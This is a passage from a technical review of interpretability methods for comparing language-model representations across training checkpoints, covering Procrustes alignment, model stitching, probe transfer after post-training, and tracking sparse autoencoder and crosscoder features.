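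The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Here it gives AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, where Σ has the stretch factors σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal, none of them negative. Substituting this into the trace gives

tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …, with Z = VᵀRᵀU.

Z is a product of rotations and reflections, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which means Z = I and

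R = UVᵀ.

The remaining error, ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), is the orthogonal Procrustes distance. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) use it as one measure of how much two layers differ.

Suppose an early checkpoint has four activations, (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training then rotates the space by a quarter turn, so they become (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). AᵀB has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with stretch factors 8 and 2. UVᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the same quarter turn. The remaining error is 10 + 10 − 2(8 + 2) = 0.

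Suppose training also doubles the last two activations, to (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The Procrustes map is still the same quarter turn, but its error is now 10 + 16 − 2(8 + 4) = 2. The table compares the Procrustes map with a permutation, which can only reorder the coordinates, and with an unrestricted linear map.

| Map | What it can do | Free numbers when d = 512 | Error after the turn | Error after the turn and doubling |
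|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder coordinates | None, only a choice of order | 8 | 18 |
| Procrustes | Rotate or reflect | 130,816 | 0 | 2 |
| Unrestricted linear | Also stretch, skew or erase directions | 262,144 | 0 | 0 |

A permutation suits the neurons of an MLP. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a single number, so training could reorder the neurons without changing the model's output, but could not freely rotate them. The residual stream does allow rotation, so a Procrustes map suits it better. The unrestricted map has the lowest error in the table because it fits the doubled signal as a change of coordinates.

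### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

An unrestricted map can fit any pair of checkpoints perfectly if there are no more examples than dimensions. Leave the centering aside and suppose that no row of A is a combination of the others. Then the matrix

W = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹B

gives AW = AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹B = B, whatever B contains. If the early activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, the rows of W are simply the two later activations. The fit would be just as perfect if B came from different texts or from a random number generator. Someone who maps the last token of 1,000 prompts in a stream 4,096 numbers wide is in exactly this position.

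A rotation is harder to misuse because it can't change lengths or angles. But unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can move a few of them close to almost any other few of similar length. Researchers should therefore test either kind of map on texts that weren't used to fit it. They should hold out whole texts rather than individual tokens, since neighboring tokens have similar activations. They can also mismatch the rows of A and B on purpose, as Duan did when repairing frozen probes without labels, to see how well the map does without a real correspondence.

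### How a map can hide the change

A more serious problem is that a flexible map can undo the change a researcher wants to detect, and testing on held-out texts won't reveal this. Suppose training leaves most of the residual stream alone but moves the plural signal to a new direction. A map fitted on sentences about keys and cabinets will move the signal back. A frozen probe then works again, even on held-out sentences, and the researcher wrongly concludes that only the coordinates changed.

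Researchers should fit the map on text unrelated to the behavior, then test it on the behavior's direction. If the fitted map is a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation and the early direction is (1, 0), the map predicts (0, 1) for the later checkpoint. If the researchers compute the later direction separately and also get (0, 1), the general change of coordinates explains the behavior's change in direction. If they get (0.87, 0.5), which is 60 degrees from the prediction, the behavior's direction changed in a way that the general change of coordinates doesn't explain. They should also test the map on some unrelated directions to learn how much error is normal.

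Neutral text can be hard to find. Almost any English text contains plural subjects, so a map fitted to study agreement will absorb any change training made to how the model represents them. When the behavior is refusal, the difficulty is that ordinary web pages contain few harmful requests. Their activations may hardly vary along the refusal direction, and the fit then barely constrains the map there. If the mapped direction fails in the other checkpoint, the cause could be a poor map rather than a change in refusal.

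### How much rotation explains

The best evidence that rotation matters comes from comparing separate training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their random seed. Each run started from different random weights, so there was no reason to expect the models to share coordinates, whereas a later checkpoint inherits its coordinates from an earlier one.

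McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one seed's activations and applied it to the other seeds' activations. McCann scored the SAE by the share of variance its reconstruction explained, where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always predicting the mean activation. Without a map between the models' activations, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven points in the network and was negative from the output of layer 2 onward. With one Procrustes rotation for each pair of models, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

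The rotations were large. For any d-dimensional rotation R, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), where I is the identity matrix, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. With d = 512, a random rotation should therefore be about √1,024 = 32 away from the identity, and the measured average was 31.99. The nearest permutation was still 29.6 away, about as expected for a random rotation, so reordering the coordinates of one seed would not have produced those of another.

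However, good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on brackets, the SAE explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A high score may therefore show little more than that the rotation aligned the directions in which the activations vary most. A stricter test is to check whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which indicates a real but loose correspondence.

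Aligning two models by rotation also doesn't show that the same components have the same function in both. After aligning the weights of pairs of bracket models as well as possible, McCann used the effect of ablating each component in one model to predict its effect in the other. The correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, with ten components per model. In McCann's tests, steering vectors used without rotation disrupted the other Pythia models 1.8 to 10 times as much as the model they came from. McCann recommends rotating a vector before using it in another model, but did not test this.

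The one comparison between checkpoints of a single Pythia run covers one layer at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The SAE scored 0.91 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 on the other and 0.73 on the other after a rotation. So rotation explains much of the mismatch here too, but it leaves a larger gap than between most seeds. The rotation's distance from the identity matrix was 16.81, so the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version was about 0.72. Part of the rotation may be noise, because the fit hardly constrains directions in which the activations barely vary.

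The coordinates of the activation space may also stabilize during training. In the bracket model, an SAE applied across steps 30,000 and 58,000 scored 0.90 to 0.95 without any map between the checkpoints, and at least 0.98 with a rotation.

### Carrying an edit between checkpoints

A behavioral test is more demanding than reconstruction because the mapped activation has to work inside the other checkpoint. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in a video model in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*. They trained the model on clips of a weight on a spring, in which red weights always swung slowly and blue ones quickly. When they then showed it a red weight swinging quickly, it often continued the clip with the weight swinging slowly, which matched the color but not the movement it had just processed.

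To correct such an error, they ran the same clip with a blue weight and recorded how the activations differed. Adding this difference to the run with the red weight usually restored the fast motion. They measured success as

recovery = (edited − original) / (target − original),

where each term is a swing frequency. If the model's original error is 2.6, the target is 5.8 and the edit produces 5.5, then recovery is 0.91. Values between 0.75 and 1.25 counted as success. The full edit succeeded in 92.4 percent of held-out cases. Keeping only its components along four directions, chosen to capture as much of the edits as possible, still succeeded in 87.8 percent.

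Wang and colleagues transferred these four coordinates between checkpoints. They took six checkpoints from each of three runs, from step 5,000 to step 100,000, and fitted a map for every ordered pair within a run. Each map was a rotation or reflection in four dimensions with a single scale factor. They then applied each map to edits for new clips and inserted the results into the other checkpoint. The median success rates for the three runs were 97, 89 and 80 percent.

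A map with so few free parameters has little room to overfit. But Wang and colleagues fitted it on the behavior's own edits, not on neutral clips, and they used a separate set of four directions and a separate insertion layer for each checkpoint. If training had rotated all the edits together relative to the rest of the network, the map would have corrected for the rotation. The test therefore shows that the edits kept the same arrangement relative to one another, and that the later checkpoint could still act on them.

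Aligning two checkpoints doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same between them. Edits also transferred between the three separately trained runs, with a median recovery of 0.94 or more, even though the runs implemented the next step differently. In one run, the effect depended mainly on the keys of a single attention head. In another, it was spread over several keys and values, and in the third it depended on the values of one head. Evidently, models with different circuits can have similar geometry. The similarity may come from the physics of the spring, since the edits vary with the weight's position and speed, which any model that learns the task has to represent.

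### Model stitching

Model stitching usually uses a connecting layer to convert the output of one model's lower layers into input for another model's upper layers. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to show that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that successful networks arrive at similar representations.

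There are two common ways to choose T. Direct matching makes T's output resemble the activation that g itself would have at that layer, so it minimizes

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖,

where f(x) and g(x) are the activations at the two layers being joined. Task loss matching ignores g(x) and trains T until the combined network gives the right answers.

Training the connecting layer on task loss can make stitching succeed even when the representations don't match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined 16 small image networks in every possible pairing of layers. Late layers of one network connected well to much earlier layers of another, though the researchers had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbors. They suspected that the connecting layer was producing unrealistic activations that happened to trigger the right answer, but their distance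 measurements were not clear enough to confirm this. Alternatively, a late layer may still carry the class of the image, which is all the connecting layer has to pass on.

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence of unrealistic activations. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten small vision transformers to sort images into ten classes. A basic check is that any given layer should be most similar to itself and, in a separate network of the same design, to the layer in the same position.

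| Measure | Finds the layer itself (ResNet, transformer) | Finds its counterpart in another network (ResNet, transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64%, 24% | 35%, 10% |
| Direct matching | 100%, 100% | 66%, 12% |
| Procrustes distance | 100%, 100% | 19%, 18% |
| Guessing | 13%, 8% | 13%, 8% |

Task loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself, even though the connecting layer started training as the identity map. Detectors trained to recognize a layer's normal activations could usually distinguish them from the connecting layer's output, often perfectly. Direct matching didn't have this problem when it succeeded. But neither direct matching nor Procrustes distance was good at finding the corresponding layer in another transformer, so these measures may be unreliable on language models. A failure under task loss matching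 is still informative, because it shows that even a connecting layer with that much freedom could not make the two halves work together.

Matching activations directly can also make networks look similar when they rely on different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes a finding by Smith and colleagues that networks relying on different cues, such as color, can still be stitched successfully. The paper reproduces the problem with direct matching and other methods. One of its networks had learned to classify images by a colored pixel that indicated the class, yet its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of a network trained on ordinary images.

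Their reply is a forward-backward test, which also checks whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. They take an ordinary image, such as a cat, and adjust a second image of random noise until the lower layers of the first network produce nearly the same activation for both. Then they train the connecting layer on many of these altered images, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test it on ordinary images. The connecting layer works on real cat images if the second network also treats the altered image as a cat. Otherwise, it learns the wrong response to a cat's activation and fails.

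Under this test, agreement between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. The test must use the second network's responses as its target. If it uses the true labels instead, it misses the difference between the networks, because the altered image keeps the label "cat" and the first network's activation hardly changes. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Language models would need another way to construct the altered inputs, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by small amounts.

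### Has post-training changed the representation or its use?

Checkpoints from the same run often share enough of their coordinates that researchers can stitch them directly, without training a connecting layer that could give misleading results. Laubrock combined direct stitching with probes and activation patching to ask whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses those representations to produce an answer.

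The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock used 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries, and compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. He scored each answer by how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human". He measured both probes and answers by d′, the distance d in the earlier formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2). A d′ of zero is chance, 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62, and a negative value means the texts are ranked the wrong way around.

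Probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the summaries. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the probes may have relied more on vocabulary and style than on a representation of authorship. The models' answers barely reflected this information and were often worse than chance. With identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average.

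The probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when applied to the tokens of the text, at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of these probes scored near the maximum, which would hide small losses, but the largest loss on the more difficult chats was only 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probes in the upper third of the network lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average. In four of the six model families, even refitted probes became less accurate there on at least one set of texts. So post-training left the representation of the text largely in place but reorganized the representation at the position that produces the answer.

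Laubrock stitched base checkpoints to checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to find where the change arises. The table shows the answers' d′ on the textbook summaries. Both models have 32 layers.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
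| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The result follows the lower layers rather than the upper ones, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the final steps toward an answer. But the last combination in Apertus did much worse than either of the models it came from, so stitching itself also affected the result. On a control task about facts, which both checkpoints judged about equally well, the combinations stayed close to the original models. This is only partly reassuring, because the models were far better than chance on the control task but close to chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

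Patching showed that, at layer 16, the change was carried mainly by the activations for the question that followed the text. Giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the text left its d′ near zero, at −0.11, while giving it the base model's activations for the question raised its d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level. The reverse swap lowered the base model's d′ to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at this layer. In Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the text's activations also carried part of the change in the lower layers, up to about layer 12.

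These findings are consistent with each other if fine-tuning changed early weights that affect what information from the text reaches the question's tokens. But they don't independently confirm each other, because stitching at a layer is the same operation as patching every position there. A patch locates a difference at a layer but doesn't identify which earlier computation produced it.

### The opposite result for negated statements

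Laubrock repeated the analysis with public data, asking whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Post-training improved several models' answers on this data. Probes reached the highest possible d′, 4.54, in every base model.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
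| Olmo 3 (Think) | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | not available | 4.54 |

Fine-tuning seems to have changed the representation in OLMo 2 and Apertus, rather than only teaching the models to use it. A refitted probe's perfect score hid this change, but a probe trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones at the same checkpoint revealed it. In the base versions of both models, this probe ranked the negated statements the wrong way around (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly (d′ of 0.69 and 3.05).

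With stitching, the improvement arose mainly in layers 9 to 16. From about the middle of the network onward, the activations at positions after the statement carried the improvement, as with authorship. The models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, inserting only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the improvement, while in Apertus the figure never exceeded 23 percent.

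In that prompt, the question came before the statement, so the task could have affected how the model processed the statement. When Laubrock put the statement first, the statement's activations at layer 12 still transferred 75 percent of the improvement in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how this model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. In two Gemma 3 models, the statement's activations transferred at most 19 and 45 percent, but these results are less reliable because the base versions rarely answered "True" or "False".

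### Changing the answers on purpose

To find out why post-training helped with one judgment and hurt the other, Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. The data contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test whether authorship examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles, with either correct or random labels.

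Training on correct labels raised d′ to 4.28 on new articles from the same source and to 2.18 on the newspaper passages, while training on random labels left both near zero. On the chats, the models trained on correct labels did worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58. The signs that give away AI-written news are misleading in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model made the same mistake, and its scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of these fine-tuned models. For the models trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04.

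Probes on the text tokens transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss, so the answers changed mostly because the model used existing information differently. At the last token, training on either correct or random labels made probes transfer less well. On the newspaper passages, the loss was 2.09 for correct labels and 0.86 for random labels, even though training on random labels barely changed the answers. A large shift in the activations where a model forms its answer therefore does not show that its behavior changed by a comparable amount.

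The experiment does not explain why OLMo 2's official fine-tuning made its authorship judgments worse. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, perhaps because it used about 2 percent of the original data and LoRA instead of full training.

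## Can sparse autoencoder features be followed across checkpoints?

Researchers build a probe or steering direction for a property they chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions from ordinary activations without labels, and researchers work out afterward what each one responds to. An SAE could therefore, in principle, reveal changes during training that nobody thought to test for.

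### How an SAE works

The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, cᵢ sets its threshold, b is an offset that all features share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

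Training adjusts the vectors and constants to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation.

A feature is one entry in this list. Its encoder vector and threshold determine when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually name it after the texts that activate it most.

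An SAE's features depend on its sparsity penalty as well as on the model. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the offset is zero. Features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If two properties often occur together in the training text, an SAE may therefore learn one combined feature even though the model represents them separately.

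### One SAE for every checkpoint

The simplest approach is to train an SAE at one checkpoint and apply it to all the others. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies a base model's SAE to preference-trained models in this way. Such an SAE works like hundreds of frozen probes, so a change of coordinates between checkpoints can make it fail, as happened in McCann's test on two Pythia checkpoints.

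Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-weight Pythia and applied it to 25 checkpoints. They took one activation, at the last token, from each of 26,074 exam questions. The SAE had 512 features, only one of which could be active at a time. A language model labeled the features, and the researchers kept only labels that made at most one mistake on ten test examples.

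Fewer than 3 percent of the labeled features were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share dropped by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps, and passed 99 percent by the end. Since each question can activate only one feature, the low early share means nearly all the questions activated the same few features, or none. The early model may not have distinguished the subjects, or may have done so in coordinates that the final SAE can't detect. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganization of the representations or a temporary problem with training.

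They also report that physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had active features from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. However, each of the early subjects has 12 to 28 features in their list, and each of the late ones has only 3 to 7. A subject with more features is more likely to have one active early, so the order may be weak evidence of what the model learned first.

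To compare model sizes, they used Procrustes maps to carry each smaller model's activations into the largest model's space. The share of active features rose from under 5 percent at 160 million weights to about 95 percent at 410 million. They take this to mean that a model needs a certain capacity to hold such concepts. But their check of the maps shows that the smaller models' arrangement of the questions also becomes much more similar to the largest model's from 410 million weights. The smaller models may therefore represent the same subjects in a different arrangement.

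In the largest model, features learned at the earliest layers were mostly inactive in the middle layers and partly active again in the last layer. This could mean that the information returns, or only that the last layer's coordinates resemble those of the first.

### A separate SAE at each checkpoint

Training a new SAE at each checkpoint avoids interpreting one checkpoint's activations with features learned from another. But each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 17 in one has no connection to feature 17 in the next. Researchers often pair the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They can measure similarity by how strongly the features' activations correlate on the same text or, if the checkpoints share coordinates, by the cosine between the features' directions.

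Two SAEs can learn different features even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features met this standard in Pythia-160m, and 30 percent in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Some unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart responded to characters inside longer words.

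When a feature disappears between checkpoints, the model may have lost it, or the new SAE may have missed it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the second possibility by training 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and counting how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. With ten times the usual training data, about 8 percent were still unstable.

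Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional region in every SAE, which suggests that the SAEs found the same region but divided it into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with an artificial dataset built from 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 that all lay in one plane. New SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Losing a single feature between checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the model lost the information, because other features may cover the same region.

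Short training makes the problem worse, and reconstruction scores don't reveal it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. An SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed them almost as well as the reference did, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million activations, 29 percent matched. A researcher who saves compute by training an SAE only briefly at each of many checkpoints may therefore see mostly feature changes that come from the SAE training, not from the model.

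Comparing SAEs across checkpoints requires a baseline, which is the share of features that match between two SAEs trained at the same checkpoint with the same data and settings but different seeds. Suppose that share is 42 percent. If 40 percent of features match between SAEs from two different checkpoints, nearly all the apparent turnover comes from retraining the SAE. If only 21 percent match, roughly half of the features that a new SAE would have found again are gone, assuming that the seed affects lasting and vanishing features equally.

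Researchers need this baseline at every checkpoint because feature stability can change during training. On a GPT-2 with random weights, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically written labels still scored well. Many features could therefore differ between early checkpoints, and still have plausible labels, even if the model itself had not changed.

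Some methods make the features more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds and built a new SAE from the most stable ones, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a penalty on large weights that raised the share of features common to different seeds from 1.9 to 22.5 percent, though that result comes from images of handwritten digits.

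In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate TopK SAEs at seven checkpoints of the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models and matched features across checkpoints if their activations correlated at 0.5 or more. The number of new features per training step fell about 40-fold over the first 1 percent of training and another 10-fold after that.

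Uneven spacing between checkpoints probably explains some of this fall. The first two intervals are 1,000 and 9,000 steps long, and most later ones are 30,000 or 40,000. If every comparison produced the same number of accidental "births", the rate per step would drop ninefold from the first interval to the second and another three- or fourfold later. The SAEs also had very little training, apparently about 256,000 activations each, although the experiments included controls with another initialization and with more training.

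In this design, a feature's persistence is better evidence than its disappearance, because a feature that recurs in independently trained SAEs is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. Stecher and colleagues found about 50 such features in each model, and well over half were already present at step 1,000. Removing them all from the larger model raised the loss by 0.52, while removing a similar number of comparably broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.14. In the smaller model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping confidence intervals. The features whose removal caused most of the increase in loss responded to byte boundaries in the text rather than to meaning.

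### Features that split or merge

One-to-one matching also gives the wrong result when a feature splits. Suppose a "plural noun" feature is active on 1,000 of 20,000 tokens. At the next checkpoint, five features for different kinds of plural noun are each active on a different 200 of those 1,000 tokens. If activity is counted as on or off, the old feature's correlation with each new one is only 0.44. With a matching threshold of 0.5, researchers would record that one feature disappeared and five new ones appeared, even though the five together cover the same tokens as the original.

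A containment score can detect this. It measures the share of tokens activating one feature that also activate another. Here, it would be 1 for each new feature measured against the old one. Stecher and colleagues use this score to relate broad features to narrow ones, and it could also compare features from neighboring checkpoints.

But a split may again come from the SAE. Paulo and Belrose note that a larger SAE can replace one general feature with several specific ones. They also describe a feature for words starting with L that does not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature activates instead. This resembles the combined feature in the earlier example, which had a lower penalty than two separate ones. The number of features and the strength of the penalty must therefore stay the same across checkpoints, but the seed can still affect where the SAE divides a concept.

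### Starting from the previous SAE

Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). It starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, so feature 17 keeps its number while its meaning can change gradually. The method also takes little compute. In their example on the 410-million-weight Pythia, the SAE at step 0 trained on 300 million tokens, and each later one trained on 5 or 15 million.

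They distinguish token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related words. A "user authentication" feature, for example, is active on both "authentication" and "getRole()" in code. They divide development into three phases. At first there are token-level features and noise, then concept-level features form, and finally both kinds settle. Some features kept their meaning, some shifted to another, and some grew from noise into a coherent group.

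Some of the examples look like merging or narrowing. Uses of "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing" formed separate clusters early in training that later merged. A feature for "firm" initially responded to both the adjective and the noun meaning a company, but by the end of training it responded only to the noun.

To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues find the 25 or so tokens in context that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They then run the same texts through an earlier checkpoint t and compute

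Mᵢ(t) = Sᵢ(t) − S_random(t),

where Sᵢ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of those activations, and S_random is the same average for unrelated activations. If the two averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the feature's progress is 0.4. Progress was high from the start for token-level features, as one would expect when even a random network gives each word its own vector. For concept-level features it mostly rose gradually.

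Rotating the activation space doesn't affect this measure. It also doesn't use the SAEs from earlier checkpoints, so inherited weights can't have produced the gradual rise. But because the examples come from the final checkpoint, the measure misses any feature that formed and later vanished. It also fails if all activations briefly become nearly parallel, because S_random then approaches 1 and progress drops to almost zero. This happened early in training in one GPT-2 model.

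Xu and colleagues measure drift by the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its final direction. They found that directions kept moving after the features' meanings had settled. Stecher and colleagues also found that meanings settled before directions, without using inherited weights. At step 1,000, their persistent features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but the features' directions were almost unrelated to their final ones. Rotating the whole residual stream would also produce this pattern, so drift alone doesn't show that the model uses a feature differently.

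Starting an SAE from an earlier SAE's weights can make features look more continuous than they are. SAE training can end at many different solutions, which is why different seeds give different features. An SAE that starts near one solution tends to stay there, even if a fresh SAE would divide the new activations differently. A feature that persists is therefore weaker evidence of continuity with inherited weights than with separately trained SAEs, but a feature that changes meaning is stronger evidence of a real change.

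Xu and colleagues tested the method by running it backward from the final checkpoint, and the overall curves looked similar. This addresses the worry that early features use up the SAE's capacity before later ones appear. But each SAE in the backward run also inherits its weights from the previous one, so we can't tell from it how much of the continuity comes from inheritance. Repeating the whole chain from a different seed, or training a few fresh SAEs along the way, would test this better.

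Later work has mostly tried other ways to identify features. Stecher and colleagues match separate SAEs after training and add ablation tests. Others use crosscoders, which learn one set of features for all checkpoints.

### Comparing the dictionaries

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160m: an SAE trained only on the final checkpoint, separate SAEs at 32 checkpoints, and one dictionary spanning all 32. Their data were the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token, rather than residual-stream activations. Each token has one row per checkpoint, whatever text it appears in, so the results may not carry over to activations, which depend on context. All the dictionaries in the table have 8,192 features.

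| Dictionary | Variance explained | Features active per row |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint only | 0.79 at that checkpoint | 1,088 |
| Separate at each checkpoint | 0.73 to 0.82 | 925 to 1,150 |
| Spanning all checkpoints | 0.78 overall | about 204 |

The SAE from the final checkpoint failed on early ones. The separate SAEs fitted every checkpoint, but they needed about five times as many active features as the spanning dictionary, and the same feature number did not refer to the same feature from one SAE to the next. The exact ratio means little, because the training settings differed and the spanning dictionary takes a token's activations from all 32 checkpoints as input at once.

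A good fit to the matrix also doesn't guarantee good predictions. When He and colleagues replaced the final unembedding matrix with this spanning dictionary's reconstruction, the loss rose by 3.76 per token, so the correct token was typically about 43 times less probable. A wider dictionary, with 24,576 features, explained 92% of the variance.

A feature's apparent history also depends on how the dictionary was fitted, even when features keep the same numbering across checkpoints. When He and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty from 0.4 to 1.8, the share of features they classed as persistent rose from about 1 percent to 83 percent. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24 percent of features were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, that share fell to 0.02 percent in the same model.

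## What do crosscoders show about features that appear, persist or vanish?

A crosscoder learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once, so researchers don't have to match features between separately trained SAEs. The dictionary that He and colleagues fitted across 32 checkpoints was a crosscoder for weights, but most crosscoders work on activations.

### How a crosscoder joins checkpoints

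Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To compare checkpoints, researchers run the same text through each one and record the activations at one layer. Write h(t) for the activation at checkpoint t. Each feature i has a separate encoder vector eᵢ(t) and decoder vector dᵢ(t) for every checkpoint, but only one strength per token:

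fᵢ = ReLU(Σₜ eᵢ(t)·h(t) + cᵢ).

The crosscoder uses these shared strengths to rebuild the activation at each checkpoint:

ĥ(t) = b(t) + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ(t).

Training minimizes the average of

Σₜ ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₜ ‖dᵢ(t)‖.

A crosscoder's training objective is the SAE's objective summed over checkpoints, except that the sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its decoder vectors.

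Suppose a "plural" feature has strength 2 on some token, and its decoder vectors at three checkpoints are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). It adds (6, 0) to the first reconstruction, (0, 6) to the second and nothing to the third. The feature therefore rotated between the first two checkpoints and vanished by the third. A crosscoder matches features by the texts that activate them, not by their directions, so it still matches them if the residual stream rotates.

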